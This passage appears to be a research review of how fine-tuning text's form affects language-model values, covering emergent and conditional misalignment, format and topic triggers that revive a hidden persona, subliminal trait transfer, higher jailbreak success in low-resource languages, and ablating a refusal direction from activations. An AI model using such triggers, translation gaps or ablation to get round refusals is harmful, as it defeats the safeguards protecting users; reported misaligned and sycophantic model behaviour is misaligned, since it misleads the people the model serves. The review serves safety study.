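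Neither of these informal experiments controlled for answer length. Length mattered a great deal in Rao and colleagues' work. Their model seemed to recover from training on risky financial advice after only 40 examples of safe advice, and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But when the safe answers were no longer than the risky ones, further risky advice did misalign it. Some crude answers in the scatological set are only two words long, so a difference in length from the normal answers could have influenced the comparison.

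The baseline is also uncertain. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, wrote in a comment on the scatological post that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B appeared misaligned by the standard method after training on several ordinary data sets. When the researchers read the answers, they found that several types of response counted as misaligned did not really show emergent misalignment. An experiment on spelling would probably be looking for small effects, and these errors could easily be as large.

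### Old words and old beliefs

Outdated words are a strong clue to when someone was writing. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and others in which training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were in the 19th century. A list of bird names contains nothing about politics or technology, so the model must have got its other 19th-century traits from what it already associated with such words.

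Old bird names are different words from the modern ones rather than different spellings of them, but spelling can also date a text. A writer who puts "shew" for "show" is probably not a modern chatbot. It is unknown whether a few hundred such spellings would have the same effect as the bird names.

A model can learn the style of old texts without adopting their beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on old astronomy texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. In the first experiment, the model's writing became more speculative and hedged, like the old texts, but explicitly Earth-centred statements fell from 3.3% to 1.9% of its outputs. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, premodern styles of explanation rose from about 31% to 65%, and Earth-centred statements also rose, from about 8% to between 14% and 16%.

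The first model adopted the style of the training texts without the belief, even though the texts argued for the belief outright. That should have made it much easier to learn than a belief merely implied by old-fashioned wording. A model can probably learn some of a speaker's habits without the rest, and which ones it learns probably depends on the model and the data. If a persona were a fixed package of traits, the style and the belief should have changed together.

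These side effects are also hard to foresee. Ye and colleagues built an automated system to search for data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and found 6,575 of them. In tests on 64 data sets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data set caused 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier model. Because the search selected for surprising effects, the results don't show how often ordinary data has them, but they do suggest that a developer can't rule out a side effect of misspelled training text just by reading it.

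### Training for warmth

The most careful experiment on tone dealt with friendliness. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

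Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on general knowledge, at 4.9. The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 points when users mentioned a false belief of their own, and to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness.

Several controls make this more convincing than the forum experiments:

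- Two of the models also learned from the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct tone. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, warmth still added 7.0 points.
- Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on one of them.
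- The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal, but fine-tuning these models to be warm left refusal unchanged and made them more willing to agree with false statements. This pattern is plausible for a warm persona, since people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings but don't usually help with crimes out of kindness. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

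Tone is still much closer to meaning than spelling is. A warm reply to a worried user might include a phrase like "your view is completely understandable", which comes close to agreeing with it. The models might have learned agreement directly from such phrases instead of inferring that a warm speaker would agree. Typos don't express reassurance or agreement, so any effect of spelling would have to come entirely from what the model infers about the writer.

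Changing the tone doesn't necessarily remove an effect of the content. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and the models' views on many unrelated subjects shifted in the direction of those answers. This happened whether the answers sounded academic or like those of a typical chatbot. The researchers suspect that the models adopted specific personas suggested by the details of the data, rather than just moving left or right.

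### When the new persona appears

A model may adopt a new persona only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the same questions included an instruction to write the answer as a string of Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, it was still 22.3%.

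The Python format is a kind of surface form because it changes how an answer looks without changing the question. The model seems to have learned to act as one character in ordinary conversation and another when the text resembles code. Later training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples did not fully remove the second character. The researchers also found that training on insecure code with an educational excuse, which had seemed safe in the original study, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

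A topic can also act as a cue. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the bored user in one question was on a fishing trip.

These results make it harder to distinguish the persona account from the possibility that values stay tied to the form in which a model learned them. If a developer added a small amount of leetspeak to a large, ordinary training set, any new persona might appear only in leetspeak, and a test in plain English would miss it. If the training set were written entirely in leetspeak, the model would have no ordinary spelling to contrast it with, so the effects might spread more widely. However, these experiments deliberately paired the cue with bad behaviour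 during training, so they cannot show whether a cue can evoke a persona when all the training text is harmless.

### Spelling on its own

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on harmless text that differed only in misspelling, leetspeak or dialect and looked for broad changes in its values. The profanity post describes plans to repeat the experiment with African American English and with autistic styles of writing, but contains no results for either.

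Some evidence supports the first step, in which a model links spelling to a kind of writer. The models that Nguyen and Rosseel tested mostly shared people's impressions, but these concerned formality, care and age, not honesty or kindness. A model that associates "nvr" with young, informal writers might become more informal without becoming less honest. Stigmatised dialects are a greater concern, because a model could have learned prejudices about their speakers, and raters may share them.

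If the persona account is right, the effect of an unusual spelling should depend on who uses it. All kinds of people make typos, so scattered typos should reveal little about a writer's character. Leetspeak is associated with hackers and gamers, and people also use it to get around filters, which might suggest a speaker who ignores rules. Because an invented cipher has no community of users, it should have little effect in this way, unless the model associates all strange text with jailbreaks.

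An experiment could test whether a model's values change because it associates a spelling with particular writers or because the text is unfamiliar. A researcher would rewrite the same harmless answers in leetspeak and in an invented respelling that no group uses, matching the two versions for token length and initial loss. They would train one copy of the model on each version, then test both copies with questions and answers in plain English. If only the leetspeak copy changed, leetspeak's associations with particular writers would be the likely cause. If both changed equally, the cause would more likely be unfamiliar text in general. A third copy could learn from the same leetspeak answers with a request for leetspeak added to every prompt. The request would explain the spelling, so a change caused by an inference about the writer should mostly disappear.

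## Whether a model learns form and content separately

Training a model on honest answers written in leetspeak teaches it both a style and a value, honesty. When tested in plain English, it might show both, only one, or neither until someone writes to it in leetspeak.

### Topic, style and facts

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, devised a way to measure separately what a model learns about topic, style and facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers, which share a topic and an academic style and contain many facts. They then had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web documents, changing only the topic, the style or the facts each time. For example, ChatGPT rewrote an abstract about a rare tumour once in a chatty style and once as an academic passage about financial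 fraud.

If two versions of a text differ only in style, any difference in the probability a model gives them must come from the style. Averaged over many pairs, this gives a measure of the model's preference:

preference for academic style ≈ average of [log p(academic version) − log p(casual version)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. If the preference rises during fine-tuning, the model has moved towards academic writing. The same subtraction can measure a preference between topics, or between true statements and altered ones.

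The models mostly learned changes in topic and style. These changes appeared within 1,000 to 10,000 documents, were strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, and required adjusting only about 0.02% of the parameters. Facts took longer to learn and needed far more of the models' capacity.

The models' preferences for topic and style also changed independently. The training abstracts were all academic, but the preference for biomedical topics grew about as much for text in other styles as for academic text, except after very little training.

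Zhang and Wu did not measure values, which are different from topics. But values may behave more like topic and style than like facts, since the changes in values that Bhatia and colleagues measured often happened very early in fine-tuning.

### Spanish in capitals

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in general conversation.

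To separate the habit of answering in Spanish from the habit of writing in capitals, Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test. The model then answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the habit it describes unsurprising, so training does less to make that habit part of the model's general behaviour.

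The method also works on values. When the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed much less emergent misalignment on the standard test.

The separation is sometimes incomplete. With GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals. When Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a fixed instruction about either habit suppressed both. They argue that a model can tie everything it learns to any pattern that stays constant in the training data, whatever the pattern means, so everything it learned looks weaker in a test that lacks the pattern. In another experiment, they taught pairs of traits such as French and playfulness, and even an irrelevant sentence at the start of each training prompt partly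 or fully suppressed some of the traits.

Using thousands of wordings of the instruction, so that no single pattern stayed constant, usually restored the wanted habit but also let through some of the unwanted one. The results vary between set-ups. In the Spanish experiment, irrelevant sentences made both habits spread more, and each result comes from a single training run.

A training set written entirely in leetspeak has a constant pattern of this kind, which a plain-English test lacks. The lesson about honesty could therefore seem to disappear in the test, even if the model had understood every word in training. Varying the respelling between examples might reduce the problem, as varying the instruction did.

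### Risky advice in five styles

O'Brien and colleagues made five versions of the risky-advice data, each combining a harmful lesson with a harmless style. They used a fixed rule to produce the capitals and GPT-4o-mini to write the German, Shakespearean and verse versions.

The published results do not show whether capitals alone change what a model learns from the advice, because even the results for each misalignment test are averages over the five versions.

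The study does show whether a model can keep the style and drop the advice. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues trained the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems behave badly only in a special mode, which a newly invented token marks. They next taught the model to hold conversations, then fine-tuned it on the risky advice with the token in every system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Finally, they tested it without the token.

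In the main version, the documents covered risky advice, misuse and AI systems going rogue. They reduced the rate of risky advice on new questions from 49% to 21%, and the average misalignment rate on six broader tests from 41% to 17%. All four styles still spread to the test questions, though capitals and verse spread less than with ordinary inoculation prompting.

When the researchers put the token back into the prompt, misalignment rose sharply, to about the level of a model that had never seen the documents, but the styles became only slightly more common. The model had associated the token much more strongly with the bad advice than with the style, so it can learn advice and style separately from the same sentences.

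This separation took a lot of tuning and did not carry over reliably to other sizes of the same model. The method did not consistently help at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made little difference to risky advice itself. Using more documents did not help either, and with 1.8 billion tokens of them, the 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 38% of the time.

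Ordinary inoculation prompting, which asks for harmful advice in the training prompts, was the stronger method overall. It reduced risky advice further, did about as well on the broader tests, and let the styles spread more. The meaning of the documents explains only part of their effect, because documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also lowered misalignment, although by less. That fits Riché and Warncke's point that a constant marker can hold back whatever a model learns alongside it.

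The styles were also easy to learn, because Nemotron had already seen German in pretraining and could probably already write in the other styles. Fine-tuning only had to make them more likely. A large model may be able to write leetspeak just as well, but it would have to learn an invented cipher from the same examples that teach the value.

### How the bad advice returns

O'Brien and colleagues found that the model started misbehaving again when prompts described the assistant as being in some special mode, even without the exact token.

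| Model | System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Misalignment on broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | Ordinary assistant | 49% | 41% |
| With the documents | Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| With the documents | Assistant in "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| With the documents | Assistant in "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| With the documents | Assistant in "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

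The word "quarantine", which is part of the token's name, undid nearly all the benefit. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were at most 2% with any of these prompts, so the words alone were not enough to cause the behaviour.

Another experiment used a cue closer to surface form. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models both for giving risky advice and for following precise formatting instructions, such as putting a title in double angle brackets or avoiding exclamation marks. They then added similar instructions to the test questions. Misalignment rose in every model, although the formatting was connected to bad advice only through training. The rise was largest in the model with no protection and very small in the one trained with inoculation prompting.

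Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, meaning that a model behaves well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembles its harmful training data. They tested cues based on form and cues based on content.

| Harmful part of the training data | Cue in the test | Form or content | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 20% of the data (GPT-4.1) | Write the answer as a Python string | Mostly form | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
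| 90 answers that match Hitler's biography (GPT-4.1) | Put the answer between a start marker and an end marker | Form | Nothing unusual | 11% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Say that the answer is for a class | Content | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% of the data (GPT-4o) | Mention fishing or the sea | Content | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

The data sets differ too much for the table to show whether form or content is the stronger cue. The Python template is also not purely form, because it contains the words "complete code here".

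The start and end markers are a cleaner test because they have no connection with Hitler. In training, they appeared with the 90 biographical answers but not with 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time, but it behaved normally without the format. So when only part of the training data has a distinctive form, a model can learn a whole persona that appears only with that form.

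Attempts to remove the behaviour often removed only part of it. When the researchers trained the model on the Hitler answers with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler in the standard test, but did so nearly every time when the prompt included that instruction. Some models also adopted the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Further training on good examples worked better for the insecure-code model. After it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when asked for a Python string, though this was about ten times its rate without that request.

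The predictability of the training text may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. In two other models, conditional misalignment increased as the training text became less probable to the model. Unusual spelling also makes text less probable, so it might strengthen the association between a value and its context. In these experiments, though, the text was less probable because another model wrote it, not because it was respelled.

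### What a model treats as similar

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that searching for wording similar to the training data works poorly as a way to find dangerous prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. With no system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.1% when the training instruction was restored.

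The researchers then tried various other prompts and ranked them separately by how much misbehaviour each one caused, how similar its text was to the training instruction, and how similar the model's activations were to those during training. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Suppressed behaviour | Model | Correlation with similar activations | Correlation with similar text |
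|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity did not predict the use of capitals at all, perhaps because an instruction to avoid capitals looks much like an instruction to use them. The activations that best predicted misalignment came from layers 16 and 32 of the two models, while those that best predicted capitals came from layers 27 and 47, close to the output. This suggests that the two behaviours depend partly on different stages of processing, but the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers chose these layers because they gave the best predictions.

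The same measurement could help in studying the effect of spelling. If leetspeak and plain English produce similar activations just before the model answers, a value learned in one should be more likely to appear in the other.

How far misalignment spreads may depend more on the task than on the topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers in 12 combinations of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to those with the same topic. A model trained to give bad medical advice would typically be more likely to give bad financial advice than a bad summary of a medical text. Respelling a question changes neither its task nor its topic, so on this evidence alone, a value learned in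 one spelling should carry over well to another.

They also built an artificial language in which every idea can take many forms, and trained a small model on it from scratch. A "misaligned" answer in this language expressed a different idea from an aligned one. The researchers trained the model to give misaligned answers in one combination of task and topic, and it began to give them in others, even though the wording of each idea kept changing. The model had evidently learned something about the ideas rather than one fixed string. However, it had seen the same range of forms during pretraining, so the experiment does not show what happens with a form it has rarely seen.

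### Accidental ties in released models

Most of these experiments deliberately paired a cue with a behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental pairings in commercial models. Developers assemble training data from many datasets, each with its own typical format and phrasing, and a model can mistake the format for a signal of what to do. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Given a list of everyday suggestions that began with "if", such as going for a walk if it is sunny, GPT-5.1 replied with computer code.

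The researchers found these cases with an automated search for failures, so the results do not show how common such errors are in normal use. When the researchers reworded each prompt in 20 ways, the failure rate fell only slightly, so the failures did not depend on one exact wording. They also traced several failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to patterns in that data.

A developer who adds refusals, jokes or moral advice in only one style could accidentally teach a model to link that behaviour to that style. SafeStyle uses the same tendency to protect a model by matching the style of refusals to the rest of the training data.

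### Traits that pass without a readable trace

Training text can also change a model's values when neither the text's meaning nor its style appears to express those values. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on text the teacher generated. Askin and colleagues describe the original demonstration, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. A teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Other students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had filtered the text to remove signs of misalignment.

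This transfer works mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the signal lies in a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stops the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of why the shared origin matters. Researchers can often give a model a trait by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. A student seems to learn something close to its teacher's steering vector, because the vector helps it predict the teacher's text. Part of the vector is specific to one model, so the vector helps a student less if the student has a different origin. Traits that steering could not produce, including a love of raccoons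 or giraffes, did not pass to students.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that student models sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite rather than the favourite itself.

A student model can pick up misalignment from a teacher without training on text the teacher wrote. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens. The student still became misaligned, more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way. When the researchers changed the text but kept the same teacher, the amount of misalignment changed, but the teacher largely determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected.

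### Does scrambling a text remove its influence?

In subliminal learning, a list of numbers that looks meaningless to a human reader can change a model's values, so text is not necessarily harmless just because people cannot read it. A reversible code differs from such a list because it keeps all of the original meaning, and a model may learn to decode it.

The known subliminal learning effect depends on the teacher and student models sharing an origin, so it does not show that scrambled text in general passes on its author's values. A person who writes about honesty on a web page has no such link to the model. If that text is scrambled beyond recovery, the model has no obvious way to learn its message, although it could still learn from the text's strange appearance.

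Text written by a related model is riskier. Scrambling it would probably weaken the transfer of traits, because it would replace many of the exact tokens that carry the signal. But paraphrasing also replaces tokens, and Askin and colleagues cite work in which traits passed through paraphrased data. No one seems to have published an experiment that respells a teacher model's output in leetspeak to test whether the trait survives.

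Subliminal learning could also interfere with experiments on spelling. Researchers often ask a language model to rewrite their training text in another style. If that model has the same origin as the model they are training, it could add its own traits to the rewritten text, which the original would lack. The capitals in the risky-advice data avoid this problem because a fixed rule produced them. A fixed rule could also produce leetspeak.

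## Whether values carry across languages and scripts

Translation changes almost every character of a text but keeps most of its meaning. If a model's values depend on meaning, a model that refuses a harmful request in English should also refuse it in Polish or Yoruba. Many people use language models in languages other than English, so translation tests this idea on a far larger scale than leetspeak or artificial codes do.

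Comparing languages is an imperfect test, though, because they differ in more than form. Models train on far more English than Yoruba, and developers write most of their safety examples in English. Automatic translation can make a harmful request milder or turn it into nonsense, and some harms are specific to one culture. Any of these could explain why a model behaves worse in one language than in another.

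### The size of the gap

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies of low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few tools for processing it. They found that models were persistently less safe in these languages than in better-resourced ones. In a 2023 experiment they describe, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages had a 79% success rate against GPT-4, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. Another study found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

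Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025) translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave them to three models. The table shows how often each model complied in seven of the 14 languages.

| Language | Script | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | Latin | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
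| Russian | Cyrillic | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | Hangul | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Gemma complied at about the same rate in English and most of the other languages, but it complied with more than half of the requests in Yoruba. Korean doesn't fit the simple explanation that models comply more in languages with less text. It has plenty of digital text, yet Llama complied with 29.2% of requests in Korean and only 9.1% in Polish.

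Safety can also vary widely between European languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested models on 1,400 harmful questions in each of 12 European languages. Language models wrote the questions directly in each language, which reduces translation errors but means the questions don't match exactly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to an average of 2.0% of questions in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The average was 18.5% in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the researchers class as low-resource. The model was as safe in Polish as in French or Spanish, with a rate of 2.3%, but the rate reached 34.6% in Latvian.

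The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-70B, at 1.6% and 4.4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did not exceed 2% in any of the 12 languages.

Frontier developers publish less about individual languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 96.3% of harmful requests and refused only 0.09% of harmless ones. The first figure could hide a failure rate of about 26% in one language, if the requests were split evenly and all the failures were in that language. That is unlikely, since *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes only minimal differences between the same seven languages. But none of the seven is as poorly resourced as Yoruba, so these results don't show whether the gap has closed where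 it was widest.

### Unsafe answers and confused ones

A confused model can look safe if researchers count only harmful answers, as happened with leetspeak, or dangerous if they count every answer that isn't a refusal.

The highest compliance rates in the research count any response that is not a refusal as compliance. They come from *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), which gave Qwen2.5-14B the same kind of requests in three more languages. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. On a stricter measure, about 16% of the Belarusian requests succeeded. The gap between the two measures may be wider in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably understands less well. The translations are also uncertain. Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was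 least confident about the Bashkir ones.

The European results provide a better check on comprehension, although Krasnodębska and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. They also tested versions of the two Llama models from which another developer had removed the tendency to refuse. These versions gave harmful answers about as often in the low-resource languages as in the better-resourced ones. The rates were 59.0% and 59.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, and 68.7% and 67.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the models had often misunderstood questions in the low-resource languages, the rates there should have been noticeably lower.

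The gap between 2.0% and 18.5% in the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model is therefore probably a real difference in refusal. This check is imperfect because removing refusal seems to have worked unevenly across languages. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 74.7% of the English questions but only 26.2% of the German ones.

The ordinary model knew the weaker languages less well, averaging 47.7% on translated MMLU exam questions in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian, compared with 57.3% in the six better-resourced languages. In those three languages it had lost some of its knowledge but could still understand a harmful question well enough to answer it. Researchers found the same dangerous combination with artificial codes.

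### Preference training in English

Safety training in one language can have a large effect in others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) showed this for toxic language in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of preference training, on 24,576 pairs of texts, all in English. Each pair had a toxic continuation of a prompt and a preferred non-toxic one. They then had the models continue about 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each.

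Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the prompts, compared with 3.9% afterwards. For Llama3-8B, the rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers attribute the smaller effect on larger models to their training method, which adjusted less than 2% of the weights. A BLOOM model trained in the same way kept its scores on exam questions in four other languages, so the improvement was not simply a loss of ability. However, the models' writing became somewhat less fluent.

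The researchers found that the same neurons, or processing units, in mGPT responded to toxic prompts in many languages. When active, these neurons also made toxic words more likely in several languages at once. English training made them less active, which explains how it could reduce toxicity in a language absent from the training data.

The improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. How much a language benefited depended on how closely the model's representations of its sentences matched those of their English translations. None of the 17 languages was as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Twi, so the experiment does not show what happens when that match is very poor.

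Earlier studies found much less transfer for refusing harmful requests. Refusal may be harder to transfer because it requires working out what the user wants, while avoiding toxic language mostly means avoiding certain kinds of words.

To test refusal directly, Krasnodębska and colleagues took the two Llama models that no longer refused and used DPO to teach them to refuse again, with different sets of languages. The table shows average rates of harmful answers.

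| Languages in the training data | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, low-resource | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

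The paper concludes that English training alone is not enough. After it, 19.8% of the larger model's answers in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak were still harmful. But much of the training's effect transferred across languages, eliminating nearly 87% of the harmful answers in six languages that were absent from the training data.

Training in all 12 languages worked best for the larger model, although it also used 12 times as many examples as training in English alone. The smaller model did better in the low-resource languages when trained only in English than when trained in all 12. This may be partly because English training often made it switch languages. The share of answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The safest model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, almost always refused in English, whatever the language of the question. A model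 may be more likely to apply a refusal learned in English if it also answers in English. Llama similarly refused more encoded requests when it first wrote them out in plain text.

These models had also learned to refuse before, and removing that tendency may have left much of the underlying ability intact. The new training could therefore have restored refusal in the other languages rather than transferred it to them for the first time.

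### Training in a language the model knows less well

Most research on transfer starts with English, but a developer who wants to know what a model learns from unusual text needs evidence about transfer from less familiar forms to plain English.

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a separate copy of the smaller model in each of the 12 languages, using the same number of examples for each. The next table shows the rates of harmful answers for four of these copies.

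| Training language | Tested in the training language | Tested in English | Tested in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 26.6% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 35.0% | 8.1% |

Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 74.7% of the English questions. Training on refusals in French nearly eliminated these answers, while training on refusals in Latvian only halved them. The model trained in Latvian had learned to refuse in that language, where it gave harmful answers to only 8.1% of questions, but much of what it learned did not carry over to English.

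This is some of the best evidence so far on teaching a value in one form and testing it in another. It suggests that a value taught in an unfamiliar form can carry over to plain English but become much weaker. The comparison uses one run per language, and results can vary a good deal between runs that differ only in their random seed. Values taught in leetspeak might weaken less than those taught in Latvian, because leetspeak keeps English grammar and vocabulary.

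### One direction for refusal

Transfer between languages makes sense if a model has a single internal mechanism for refusal. Wang and colleagues looked for one in models' activations. They gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in one language, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

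The resulting direction, r, separates the two groups. The researchers calculated a candidate for r at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then tested which candidate reduced refusal most when removed. They rejected candidates that changed the model's other behaviour too much.

To remove the direction, they subtracted the part of each activation that lay along it:

new activation = x − (x · u)u

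Here x is the original activation, and u is r scaled to a length of 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0) and u is (1, 0), so removing the direction turns an activation of (4, 3) into (0, 3). This sets to zero only the number that distinguished the two groups. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations, which should make a model refuse more.

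When Wang and colleagues removed a direction calculated from English requests, models complied with far more harmful requests in every language tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as well, typically raising compliance to 90% or more. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages. These interventions changed the models' behaviour, so they are stronger evidence of a mechanism shared across languages than a correlation would be.

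The method is biased towards finding agreement between languages. Before calculating each direction, the researchers discarded harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer. A direction for German therefore describes what happens when the model is inclined to refuse a harmful request in German, but doesn't show how often it is inclined to refuse.

Yoruba was again an exception, with the English direction reducing Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues argue that models represent harmful and harmless requests less distinctly outside English, which gives the refusal mechanism a weaker signal. They measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups are clearly separate and is near 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. The lower scores outside English support their argument, but poor separation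 on this measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama complied with only 3.5% of the German requests and 82.9% of the Yoruba ones, even though German had the lower score.

### Shared, but not equally strong

Ivanova repeated the experiment with her three languages and found that the English direction still mattered in all of them. Removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to nearly 100%. In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance was already so high that it could hardly rise, so she calculated how much of the remaining room the change used up:

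share of remaining room = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (100% − compliance before)

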